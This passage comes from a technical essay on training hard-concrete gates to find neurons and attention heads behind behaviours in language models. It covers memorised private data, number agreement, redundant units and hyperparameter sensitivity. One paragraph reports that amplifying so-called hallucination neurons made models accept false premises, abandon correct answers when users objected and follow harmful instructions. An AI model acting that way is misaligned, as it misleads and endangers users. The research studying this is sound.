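$$\ell(z) + \lambda\sum_i P(z_i \neq 0).$$

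Training closes whatever the behaviour can do without, so the units left open should pass the keep test.

Voita and colleagues applied this loss to attention heads in a model that translates English into Russian. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence, has 6 layers of 8 heads. Before pruning, they labelled heads by function. Positional heads attend to a neighbouring word, syntactic heads link words such as a verb and its subject, and one head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. They put a hard-concrete gate on each of the 48 heads and trained with several values of $\lambda$.

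On news-style text, a model with 10 heads scored within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, a model with 4 heads scored only 0.25 points below the full model. A subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads for every previously identified function. Nearly all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed, although no term in the penalty explicitly pushes gates toward 1.

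Voita and colleagues froze only the decoder, which writes the Russian sentence, so that it could not take over the functions of pruned heads. They kept training the encoder's weights along with its gates, and the remaining encoder heads did take over some of those functions. In the smallest models, positional heads began to track syntax as well. The last 4 heads are therefore enough for translation after retraining, but they may not have been enough in the original model.

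In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, put one gate on each attention head, and trained the gates on ordinary next-token prediction. Their gates are plain numbers between 0 and 1, without the hard-concrete noise. Without a penalty, gates can stay open both on heads that a task needs and on heads that merely do no harm. To separate the two, they fit the gates twice from a shared starting point, once with a small push towards 0 and once with a small push towards 1. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open under the first push, interfering if its gate closes even under the second, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push both times. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the same scheme to heads involved in overconfident errors.

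Training will close an interfering head even without a penalty, because closing it improves the model's predictions. An ordinary keep loss therefore closes both heads that do nothing and heads that make the predictions worse, and we can't tell from a closed gate which kind of head it was.

### Destroying the behaviour by closing few units

The destroy loss reverses both terms:

$$-\ell(z) + \lambda\sum_i P(z_i = 0).$$

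Open gates carry no penalty, and each closed gate adds a penalty of $\lambda$. The selected units are now the ones whose gates closed, so a ranking must start from the lowest gate parameters instead of the highest. This setup corresponds to the removal test.

On its own, this loss can be lowered easily by breaking the whole model, since a network that produces gibberish no longer recites an email address. The first term can also keep improving without limit. Even after the text is forgotten, lowering a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred million adds 4.6 to $\ell$, more than lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 does. The destroy loss therefore needs a second term that protects everything else.

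Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, train gates in this way to find units that store personal information. They use GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and text from Enron emails and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Training alternates between a step that lowers the probability of the private tokens and one that lowers the ordinary language-modelling loss on the text. Both steps include the penalty on closed gates, and the weights stay frozen throughout. The gates cover units in both the attention blocks and the feed-forward layers, but the share of selected units was highest in the feed-forward layers.

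As they lowered the penalty weight, the share of selected units on the court judgments rose from almost zero to 3.5%, and accuracy on the private tokens fell to nearly zero. Once the share passed 2%, accuracy on other text began to fall too. They chose a compromise between lowering accuracy on the private tokens and preserving it on other text. The table gives the percentage of tokens that the model predicted correctly before and after they switched off the selected units.

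| Model and text | Private tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 125M, court judgments | 31.9 → 18.1 | 59.1 → 50.2 |
| 1.3B, court judgments | 63.3 → 20.0 | 80.0 → 74.7 |
| 125M, Enron emails | 45.8 → 5.6 | 55.6 → 52.4 |
| 1.3B, Enron emails | 52.2 → 17.7 | 67.1 → 63.2 |

The removal is selective but incomplete, and it also lowers general accuracy. In the smaller model on court judgments, private accuracy dropped by 13.8 points and general accuracy by 8.9. The main comparison is with other privacy methods, such as retraining on censored text, so it doesn't measure how much damage removing an equal number of random units would do.

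Their penalty also has a loophole, because it counts only gates that are exactly closed. With the usual constants, a gate at $\log\alpha = 0$ passes half of the activation on average but is exactly 0 in only 17% of samples. Training can thus halve a neuron's influence while incurring about a sixth of the penalty for removing it. A penalty on $1 - P(z_i = 1)$ would also count partly closed gates.

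A protecting term can also single out one part of a behaviour. For example, a model that sees ten pairs of opposites in its prompt must work out that the task is to give opposites, and then produce one. Nam and colleagues trained gates to forget tasks posed through such examples while retaining the same tasks posed through a written instruction. They trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth. Accuracy with examples fell to zero on the held-out task, while accuracy with instructions often stayed close to normal. But on turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 21%. When they instead trained gates to forget instructions and retain examples, accuracy on the same task fell from 98% to 92% with examples and to zero with instructions.

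### Changing the output by overwriting few units

Both losses so far switch units off. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, instead look for units that can push the model from one specific answer to another. They replace a hidden vector $h$ with

$$\hat h = (1-m)\odot h + m \odot b,$$

where $m$ is a hard-concrete mask and $b$ is a vector of replacement values that training learns along with it. An entry of $m$ has the opposite meaning to a gate elsewhere: 0 leaves the unit alone, and 1 overwrites it. If the model prefers the word $d$ and the target is $t$, the loss is the ratio of their probabilities,

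$$\frac{P(d \mid \hat h)}{P(t \mid \hat h)},$$

and the intervention succeeds when the ratio falls below 1. A penalty on the expected number of overwritten units keeps the intervention small. Another term discourages changes in the model's other predictions.

Their model is an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a hidden state forward. It has 1,300 hidden units in two layers. In the number-agreement task, they overwrite units at the subject of a sentence such as "The kid behind the tree avoids" to make the model prefer "avoid". In the pronoun task, they change the pronoun in sentences like "The ranger yelled because he". The first task has 11,000 training and 1,000 test sentences, and the second has 2,673 and 200.

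When De Cao and colleagues intervened only at the subject, overwriting an average of 5.7 units flipped the verb in 91.5% of sentences, and 5.3 units flipped the pronoun in 93.9%. When they overwrote the same units at every word before the prediction, 2 units were enough for 95.8% of the verbs and 3 for 99.9% of the pronouns. The selected units also differed between the two versions. For verbs, unit 776 appeared in every run of the every-word version but in only a fifth of the subject-only runs. They suggest that the units found at the subject set up a memory that other units then hold.

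Lakretz and colleagues (2019) had earlier zeroed units one at a time in the same LSTM and found unit 776. The learned mask also selected unit 79, which their search had missed. Searching for units jointly may explain this, but the replacement values also changed from zero to learned ones, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

De Cao and colleagues also compare hard-concrete gates with REINFORCE and integrated gradients (IG) on verbs, intervening at the subject. The limits on REINFORCE set how many units it may overwrite.

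| Method | Units | Sentences flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-concrete | 5.7 | 91.5% | 0.5 hours |
| REINFORCE, tight limit | 6.0 | 87.6% | 3.6 hours |
| REINFORCE, loose limit | 20.0 | 100% | 5.2 hours |
| IG, fewest units | 7 | 22.5% | not given |
| IG, most units | 26 | 31.5% | not given |

With a similar number of units, REINFORCE comes within 4 points of hard-concrete gates but takes seven times as long. This is consistent with its noisy gradient estimates, which would slow the search without preventing it from finding a good solution.

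The apparently much larger gap to IG reflects differences in both which units were selected and what values they were set to. De Cao and colleagues set IG's units to zero, whereas their own method learned the best value for each unit. Setting units to zero is a poor way to turn a singular into a plural, since it may remove the number information without supplying the opposite. A fair comparison would learn replacement values for IG's units too. The 22.5% is therefore weak evidence about whether IG ranks units well.

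The change loss also measures how units can control the model's output, which may differ from what they normally do. Most of the learned values for verbs lie close to $-1$ or $1$, the limits of what an LSTM unit can output. A unit that flips the verb at an extreme value may have little effect over its usual range. De Cao and colleagues conclude that the units they found play no other discernible role, because the model's other predictions barely changed. But they averaged this change over the words of the sentences on which they intervened, which came from templates with small vocabularies, so the units could still affect other predictions on different kinds of text.

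### Three neurons and several answers

A small example shows how the method and the loss affect the selection. Suppose a model has three neurons with gates $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the loss on some behaviour is

$$f = (1-a)(1-b) + 0.05\,(1-c).$$

Neurons $a$ and $b$ are redundant. The first term is zero if either is fully on, and the loss rises by 1 if both are off. Neuron $c$ makes a small contribution of its own. The intact model has all gates at 1 and a loss of 0.

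The rankings disagree about which neuron matters most. With higher scores for neurons that lower the loss, they give:

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out misses the redundant pair, as before, and here the gradient does too, because the slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is $-(1-b)$, which is 0 at $b=1$. Both methods rank the least important neuron first. IG moves all three gates from 0 to 1 together. When they are all at $t$, the benefit of raising $a$ is $1-t$, which averages 0.5 over the path. So IG splits the credit between $a$ and $b$, and the three scores add up to the full change of 1.05.

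We train a mask with $\lambda = 0.1$. If every gate is exactly 0 or 1, we can list each possible selection of neurons and its objective value.

| Open gates | Loss $f$ | Keep cost, $f$ + 0.1 per open gate | Destroy cost, $-f$ + 0.1 per closed gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| $a$, $c$ (or $b$, $c$) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $a$ (or $b$) | 0.05 | **0.15** | 0.15 |
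| $c$ | 1 | 1.10 | **−0.80** |
| none | 1.05 | 1.05 | −0.75 |

Training with the keep loss opens either $a$ or $b$ and closes the rest. Both choices score 0.15, so chance decides between them. If we treat the gates as coin flips that are open with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, raising $p_a$ lowers the expected loss at a rate of $1-p_b$ and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.1. If both gates start half open, both open further until they reach 0.9, where the two rates cancel. This balance is unstable. If random draws push $p_b$ to 0.91, opening $a$ further would raise the penalty more than it lowers the expected loss, so $a$ starts to close, which increases the benefit of opening $b$. One gate ends up open and the other closed, and a different random seed can reverse the result.

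Suppose training picks $a$. Like any half of an OR pair, $a$ passes the keep test, with a loss of 0.05, and fails the removal test. Someone who used the keep loss to find what to delete would therefore delete the wrong set. Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't fix this. Below 0.05, training also keeps $c$, but at any positive $\lambda$, keeping both $a$ and $b$ increases the penalty without reducing the loss.

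Because the search covers subsets jointly, the destroy loss is lowest when $a$ and $b$, the only pair whose removal breaks the behaviour, are both closed. Gradient descent may still fail to find this minimum. Closing $a$ lowers the loss only if $b$ is already closed more than 10% of the time. If training starts with every gate open 95% of the time, closing either gate alone raises the loss, so both gates drift back to open and no neurons are selected.

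The results reverse when the behaviour needs two neurons together. If the loss is $1-ab$, the keep loss opens both neurons, while the destroy loss closes only one, again by chance, because closing one is enough to break the behaviour. Neither loss is therefore sure to find every neuron involved in a behaviour, since the keep loss can miss redundant neurons and the destroy loss can miss the partner of a neuron it has closed.

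Ranking the neurons by gate parameter also fails to recover $b$. In the keep case, once $a$ is open, $b$ has no effect on the loss, so the penalty pushes its gate down at full strength. Neuron $c$ still lowers the loss by 0.05, so the net downward push on its gate is half as strong. With enough steps of plain gradient descent, the order becomes $a$, $c$, $b$. The top two are then $a$ and $c$, whereas the top two by IG are $a$ and $b$.

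The change loss can give yet another answer if the replacement values are unbounded. With $b$ on, no value of $a$ affects the output. But setting $c$ to $-19$ raises the loss by exactly 1, as much as removing $a$ and $b$ together. A single unit can have a large effect at a value it never takes without intervention, so the near-extreme values in the LSTM deserve some caution.

### Redundant units in real models

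Something similar to the tie between $a$ and $b$ occurs in Llama. Nam and colleagues fit their gates with ten random seeds for each model and task. On a set of syntax problems, between 68% and 73% of the attention heads were facilitating in at least one run, depending on the model, but only 0.7% to 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. So almost every head found necessary in one run was dispensable in another. The results for mathematics were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run. Nam and colleagues take the variation between runs as evidence that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each enough for the task, though some of the variation could also come from the fitting procedure.

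A more direct test switches off every combination of a few units. Qin, Yu and colleagues did this for four units in each of two small Llama 3.2 models in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025). They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value is worse.

| Units set to zero | 1-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
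| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In both models, any one of the four units is enough to prevent the collapse, so this is an OR arrangement with four members instead of two. A leave-one-out test would measure a change of at most 0.6 points of perplexity for any of them. Removing three can have a larger effect, and one combination more than doubled perplexity in the larger model, but removing the fourth does far more damage.

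Qin and colleagues found these units by adding noise to the model's input and ranking units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the units cumulatively in that order until perplexity had risen tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 units across 21 models. In three models with roughly 70 billion parameters, zeroing up to 1,000 units chosen by two common rankings, activation size and gradient size, did far less damage than zeroing the few units they had found. Their own method also starts from a ranking, so the result does not show that rankings must fail. A suitable score can place all the members of a redundant group near the top, and removing units cumulatively then reveals their interaction.

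This result may not apply to feed-forward neurons, for two reasons. First, most of the critical units sit in the down projection, the matrix called $V$ in the first section, so they are probably entries of a layer's output $o$ and not of its hidden vector $h$. Second, the ranking favours units with large activations, for which zero may be a very abnormal value. Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not outliers in scale, because the collapse looks the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out a rounding problem but does not show that the activations are of ordinary size, so some of the damage could still be spoofing.

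Whatever its cause, the collapse matters for the destroy loss. With these units off, three large models scored zero on all seven benchmarks, from coding to factual questions. Closing a few such gates would therefore "remove" any behaviour while adding very little to the sparsity penalty. The language-modelling term of Chen and colleagues guards against this failure. Training might also fail to find the group, because at $\log\alpha = 0$ all four gates are exactly closed together in only about one sample in 1,250, although nearly closed gates may also provide some signal.

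### Classifiers fitted to activations

Some methods select neurons by fitting a classifier to predict a label from recorded activations, with a sparsity penalty that leaves few neurons in use. They never run the model with a neuron switched off. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) credits Gurnee and colleagues with formalising this in 2023 as $k$-sparse probing, where the classifier may use only $k$ neurons.

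Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, use the approach to find neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. They have six language models answer trivia questions, then label each answer true or false. For each feed-forward neuron, they measure how much it contributes relative to the layer's total output. They fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these measurements and select the neurons with positive weights.

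Fewer than one neuron in a thousand had a non-zero weight. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, classifiers on the selected neurons identified false answers with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. The advantage mostly carried over to biomedical questions and questions about nonexistent things. The one clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B on the questions about nonexistent things, where the selected neurons reached 43.1% and the random ones 50.6%.

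Such a classifier finds neurons that carry information about the label, but the model may not use that information. Add to the three-neuron example a fourth neuron $d$ whose activation is an exact copy of $a$'s, but whose output vector is zero. A classifier can use $d$ just as well as $a$. A gate on $d$ would have no effect on the loss, so the keep loss would close it and the destroy loss would leave it open. A classifier can also miss neurons that the model needs. A neuron with the same activation on every input cannot help a classifier tell true from false answers, even if the model breaks without it.

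Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate intervention after the selection, in which they multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, meaning they were more likely to accept a false premise, drop a correct answer when the user objected, or follow a harmful instruction. This is causal evidence that the neurons can influence compliance. It doesn't show that they are the main neurons behind hallucination, or that no other neurons would have as strong an effect.

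Cavus and colleagues tested that second point on Gemma 3 4B with stricter labels, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. The L1 penalty selected between 4 and 10 of the 348,160 neurons, depending on the dataset and run. Nineteen of 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they resampled the training data, the overlap between two selections averaged 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. When they replaced the L1 penalty with a squared (L2) penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked near the top.

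As with $a$ and $b$, the sparsity penalty on the gates picks one of several near-equivalent neurons. Two neurons are interchangeable for the classifier if their activations rise and fall together, but for the gates only if either neuron can produce the behaviour.

Cavus and colleagues' interventions had small effects. Switching off nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. About one percentage point of the drop was therefore specific to the selected neurons. The label "hallucination neurons" is also awkward, since switching them off made the model slightly less accurate.

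## Why does the selection depend on the hyperparameters?

Before training the gates, a researcher has to choose the hyperparameters, the numbers that training does not learn. These are the penalty weight, the starting value of the gates, the temperature, the learning rate and the number of steps. Most of them act through one formula. With plain gradient descent, each step changes a gate parameter by

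$$\Delta\log\alpha_i = -\eta\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\log\alpha_i} + \lambda\,p_i(1-p_i)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_i$ is the probability that the gate is not closed. The second term comes from the penalty and always pushes the gate towards closing. The first comes from the behaviour loss and pushes the gate open if opening it helps, but it is zero whenever clipping has fixed the sampled gate at 0 or 1.

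Both pushes depend on the current value of $\log\alpha$. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line as one gate opens, by $g$ in total. Averaging over the noise, with the usual constants, gives these values:

| $\log\alpha$ | Average gate | Samples strictly between 0 and 1 | Push from the penalty | Push from the loss | Gate opens if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 8% | 0.076 λ | 0.023 g | g > 3.3 λ |
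| 0 | 0.50 | 66% | 0.140 λ | 0.219 g | g > 0.64 λ |
| 2.2 | 0.88 | 33% | 0.021 λ | 0.100 g | g > 0.21 λ |
| 4 | 0.98 | 8% | 0.004 λ | 0.023 g | g > 0.16 λ |

Under an exact L0 penalty, a neuron is worth keeping when $g > \lambda$. With hard-concrete gates, the threshold depends on where the gate starts. When $g = 0.4\lambda$, the gate opens if it starts at 2.2 but closes if it starts at 0. A gate keeps moving in the direction it first moves, because opening it shrinks the penalty's gradient faster than the loss's gradient. Two researchers using the same model, text and $\lambda$ can therefore select different neurons, even with unlimited training and no sampling noise.

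### The penalty weight

Raising $\lambda$ raises the price of every open gate, so fewer stay open. It can also change which neurons are the best choice. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ together produce a behaviour perfectly, while neuron $c$ alone produces it fairly well:

$$f = (1-ab)(1-0.7c).$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalized loss is 0.2 if we keep $a$ and $b$ and 0.4 if we keep $c$, so we select $a$ and $b$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it is 1.0 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.8 for $c$, so we select $c$. The two selections share no neurons, so we can't assume that the neurons selected at a high $\lambda$ are a subset of those selected at a low one.

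The number of open gates can also change very unevenly with $\lambda$. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* trained LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, at five penalty weights. The table gives the expected share of gates that were not closed at the end of training.

| λ | Gates not closed |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 93.0% |
| 0.001 | 92.8% |
| 0.01 | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 42.3% |
| 1 | 13.0% |

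Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 changed almost nothing, but raising it to 0.1 closed half the gates. In ResNet18, a larger image network, the share of open gates stayed above 80% as $\lambda$ rose over several orders of magnitude, then fell below 40%. In a Wide-ResNet, $\lambda = 1$ closed every gate in at least one layer.

The formula suggests two reasons for this pattern. At a low $\lambda$, the penalty may be too weak to move the gates far from their starting values within the training time. At a higher $\lambda$, the penalty for keeping a neuron exceeds the benefit of many neurons at once if their benefits are similar.

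Getting a particular number of open gates therefore takes trial and error. In one test, *Controlled Sparsity* repeatedly halved the range of candidate values for $\lambda$ until the share of open gates was within one percentage point of 50%. This took at least six complete training runs on a small digit classifier, even though the first two values of $\lambda$ had been chosen so that the target lay between them.

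### Summing or averaging the penalty

The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on whether the code sums or averages the penalty over neurons. Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 feed-forward neurons. If the code sums the penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$ adds 0.001 to the loss for each open gate, so keeping 0.5% of the neurons adds about 2.6. If it averages, the same $\lambda$ adds at most 0.001 in total, even with every gate open. We would need $\lambda \approx 524$ to get the same penalty per gate as with the sum.

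Averaging the penalty over neurons also makes each neuron's contribution depend on the size of the model. Pythia-6.9B has about 14 times as many neurons as the smallest GPT-2, so with the same $\lambda$, each neuron adds about a fourteenth as much to the penalty. The loss on memorised text is also an average, taken over 48 suffix tokens, and summing it instead would have the same effect on the balance between loss and penalty as dividing $\lambda$ by 48.

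Louizos and colleagues use a third convention, dividing the penalty by the number of training examples. *Controlled Sparsity* divides it by the number of weights. Its Wide-ResNet has 36.5 million weights and 50,000 training images, so the same $\lambda$ gives a penalty 730 times stronger when divided by the number of images than when divided by the number of weights.

Published values of $\lambda$ can be hard to interpret because the code may sum the penalty over neurons or average it. Chang and colleagues write their penalty as a sum. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, reuse Chang and colleagues' code on a smaller model and try $\lambda = 100$, 500 and 1000. If the code summed the penalty, each open gate would add at least 100 to the loss, while guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 11. Training would then close almost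 every gate. Their model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, so with averaging each open gate would add between 0.001 and 0.01, which is much more plausible. This suggests that the code averages the penalty or rescales it in some other way.

### The starting value

Starting with the gates almost fully open keeps the model close to its normal state, but then the gates barely move. At $\log\alpha = 4$, only 8% of samples carry any gradient from the loss, and the penalty's gradient is about 38 times smaller than at 0. If a neuron is useless, only the penalty affects its gate. With plain gradient descent and $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, that gate needs about 110 steps to get from $\log\alpha = 0$ to $-2.4$, where the noise-free gate closes. It needs about 550 steps from 2.2 and about 2,850 from 4. If training stops after 1,000 steps, a gate that started at 4 still looks open, even though its neuron is useless.

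Starting at 0 avoids the delay but damages the model at the first step, because every neuron then passes on half its activation on average. This damage may hide which neurons the behaviour needs. Suppose the behaviour needs ten neurons at once, with loss $1 - z_1 z_2 \cdots z_{10}$. The benefit of opening one gate is then proportional to the product of the other nine, which averages 0.002 for a starting value of 0, 0.31 for 2.2 and 0.81 for 4.

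With $\lambda = 0.05$, keeping all ten neurons gives a penalty of 0.5, which is better than losing the behaviour and getting a loss of 1. But from a starting value of 0, the loss pushes each gate up with a force of 0.0004 while the penalty pushes it down with a force of 0.007, so on average all ten gates close. From 2.2, the upward force is 0.031 and the downward force is 0.001, so all ten open. The upward force is weaker at 4, where it is 0.018. A moderately high starting value works best in this example, but the best value would be different for another behaviour.

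Researchers often express the initial value of $\log\alpha$ as a dropout rate $\rho$, with $\log\alpha = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. The name is a little misleading because at a dropout rate of 10% ($\log\alpha = 2.2$), the gate is exactly zero in only 2.2% of samples, though it is partly closed in many others.

*Controlled Sparsity* compared starting rates of 30% and 5% on ResNet-50, a large image classifier, with the same target for the final number of open gates. Both runs reached the target, but the one that started at 5% had lower validation error throughout training and at the end. These runs also trained the weights, so the network could partly adapt to the initial damage, which a frozen model can't do.

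Other methods that learn what to remove can be just as sensitive to their hyperparameters. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) tested variational dropout, which learns a noise level for each weight and then removes the noisiest weights. On ResNet-50, the method worked when the logarithm of the noise variance started at $-15$, but starting it at $-10$ lowered accuracy and starting it at $-20$ removed no weights.

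### Temperature

Lowering the temperature $\beta$ pushes the gates closer to 0 or 1, but fewer samples then have a nonzero gradient. At $\log\alpha = 0$, 66% of samples lie strictly between 0 and 1 when $\beta = 2/3$, but only 12% do when $\beta = 0.1$. Those samples can have much larger gradients, because the gate's maximum slope rises from 0.45 to 3. The gradient estimates are noisier as a result, since most samples contribute zero and a few contribute a lot. Raising $\beta$ to 1 puts 83% of samples strictly between 0 and 1, which gives smoother gradients but trains the mask on a model in which many neurons are only partly on.

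Temperature also changes the penalty, because the probability that a gate is not closed depends on $\beta$. With $\log\alpha = 0$, lowering $\beta$ from 2/3 to 0.1 increases the share of exactly closed samples from 17% to 44% and the penalty's gradient with respect to $\log\alpha$ from $0.14\lambda$ to $0.25\lambda$. Changing only the temperature therefore also changes the starting damage and the effective penalty weight, so a researcher may need to tune both again.

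### Learning rate and number of steps

If the gates' learning rate is too low, they can end training almost where they started. *Controlled Sparsity* shows this with a Wide-ResNet whose gates began at a dropout rate of 30%, so 92.0% of them were expected to be non-zero. After 200 passes through the data with a gate learning rate of 0.1, the expected share was 92.3%, and the final network kept 99.8% of its weights. With a learning rate of 6, the expected share was 91.2%, but the gates had moved apart towards 0 and 1, and the final network kept 94.0% of its weights. Because the expected share is nearly the same in both runs, it is a poor check on whether the gates have learned anything. A histogram of the noise-free gates shows the difference between the runs.

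A learning rate of 6 would be far too high for many other optimisers. These runs used gradient descent with momentum, where a small gradient produces a small step. Adam instead divides each gradient by its recent size. For a useless neuron, the penalty is the only source of gradient, so Adam moves its gate by about $\eta$ per step almost regardless of $\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the gate gets from 4 to $-2.4$ in about 640 steps, so the estimates of thousands of steps above do not apply. Under Adam, $\lambda$ matters mainly for neurons where the penalty competes with the loss.

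The number of steps affects the selection even when $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are well chosen, particularly when we rank neurons by gate parameter. If all gates start at the same value, the penalty lowers them equally in the first step, so only the loss can put them in order. The slope of the loss with respect to a gate is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_i} = h_i\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial(z_i h_i)},$$

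which is input times gradient with a replacement value of zero, apart from the sign, computed on the partly masked model. After one step of plain gradient descent, then, ranking by $\log\alpha$ gives a noisy version of an attribution ranking. The interactions between neurons that motivate mask learning can only influence the order later, as the other gates change.

Longer training creates a different problem if we select a fixed percentage of neurons, because the number we select may not match the number of gates that $\lambda$ leaves open. In Pythia-6.9B, the top 0.5% of a layer is about 82 neurons. If $\lambda$ leaves only 20 gates open in that layer, the other 62 selected neurons have closed gates, and their order depends on how fast each gate fell and when training stopped. In the three-neuron example from the previous section, this put the weak neuron $c$ ahead of the redundant neuron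 $b$. If $\lambda$ instead leaves 500 gates open, we have to choose 82 neurons from those 500, and the gradients that could separate them are fading. We therefore still need to tune $\lambda$ when we select a fixed percentage.

### Hundreds of runs without a sparse ResNet

Tuning can fail on large networks. Gale and colleagues applied L0 penalties to two of them, training the weights and gates together, with one gate per weight. On a Transformer that translates English into German, the method worked well, and up to medium levels of sparsity it was among the best they tested. But on ResNet-50, every one of several hundred runs either kept its accuracy and removed nothing, or removed weights and did no better than random guessing.

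They tried 320 settings, combining four starting values, 20 penalty weights and four combinations of other regularisers, but none helped. Doubling the training time, starting the gates lower, changing the temperature and changing the formula for the final gates did not help either.

Gale and colleagues also noticed that a Wide-ResNet could look sparse during training but have no sparsity in its final form. Many weights were zero in some of the training samples, but the noise-free formula used for the final network left all of them non-zero.

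Three years later, *Controlled Sparsity* produced sparse networks of both kinds after two changes. One was a separate, higher learning rate for the gates, which Gale and colleagues do not list among the settings they varied. The other was to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the original method, this penalty shrinks when a gate closes, so it favors closing gates whatever the value of $\lambda$. In one test with a target of 30% closed gates, about 60% closed.

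With both changes, a Wide-ResNet trained with an ordinary L0 penalty kept 13% of its weights and had a validation error of 4.56%, the same error as in a run that kept nearly all the weights. For ResNet-50, *Controlled Sparsity* used [a limit on the number of open gates](#can-the-tuning-be-avoided) instead of a fixed $\lambda$, so its success on that network does not come from the two changes alone.

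This history shows that a failed search is weak evidence against the method, because even a search over hundreds of settings can hold fixed the hyperparameter that needed to change. We can't infer from it which values to use on a frozen language model, where weight decay has nothing to act on.

### How researchers have tuned gates on language models

Chang and colleagues report that hard-concrete gates and Slimming, their L1 mask, were both sensitive to the hyperparameters. Both methods require tuning the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and $\lambda$, and the gates also require tuning the temperature and the starting value. Chang and colleagues tuned on five sequences from each dataset and tested on the rest. The paper doesn't give the chosen values or the results for other settings, so a reader can't tell how much worse a slightly different setting would have been. Their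 released code includes a run script for each method.

Integrated gradients (IG) has one comparable setting, the number of points on the path, and Chang and colleagues found that raising it from 20 to 300 did not improve their results. Hard-concrete gates have five settings, so trying three values of each gives 243 combinations. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, gate training took about one minute per sequence on Pythia-6.9B, so testing every combination on five sequences would take about 20 hours. In practice, researchers try fewer combinations and may miss good ones.

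Ghosal and colleagues searched three values of $\lambda$, each with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 training steps. They used five sequences and copied the remaining settings from Chang and colleagues, who had tuned them on different models. Neither group reports how its unsuccessful combinations performed.

Their tuning criterion is also questionable. They chose the setting with the lowest validation loss after switching off the selected neurons, and validation loss measures damage to the model's general ability. Selecting neurons that do nothing would give a perfect score. The criterion could favour settings that find the wrong neurons, although all nine settings may have found enough relevant ones to avoid this. Scoring each setting on both how much the model forgets the target text and how much its performance on other text suffers would rule out selecting neurons that do nothing.

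A sweep is more informative when researchers report the results at every setting, as Chen and colleagues did for the gates on private information, because readers can then judge the trade-off themselves.

### Running the same settings again

Even with every hyperparameter fixed, the selection can change from run to run because gate training draws new random numbers at each step. *Controlled Sparsity* repeated its runs five times, and the share of open gates varied little. For a Wide-ResNet at $\lambda = 0.01$, it was 61.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 percentage points. These figures don't show whether the same gates stayed open each time. In the earlier example with redundant neurons $a$ and $b$, every run selects exactly one neuron, but two runs select the same one only half the time.

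Nam and colleagues repeated their fits and found that very few attention heads were necessary for syntax problems in every run, which shows how large this gap can be. Resampling the training data can have a similar effect, as Cavus and colleagues found for sparse classifiers.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one of their tests, using different random seeds to choose which neurons stored a newly taught text. The average scores barely changed, which shows that they don't depend on one lucky choice of neurons. However, the repeats didn't measure whether training the gates twice on the same model selects the same neurons.

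Two runs can have similar average scores and still select different neurons. If each finds 50% of the relevant neurons, they may have none in common, whereas runs that each find 90% must share at least 80% of the relevant neurons.

One could check this directly by running ten seeds on one sequence, which would take about ten minutes on Pythia-6.9B at a minute per run. By comparison, a single IG ranking took Chang and colleagues about 43 minutes. One could then compare the number of neurons that two runs share with the number expected by chance. Two random selections of 82 neurons from a layer of 16,384 share 0.4 neurons on average, so even an overlap of 10 would show that the selections weren't random. It would also mean that most of each selection was replaceable or due to noise.

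### Choices that a ranking also needs

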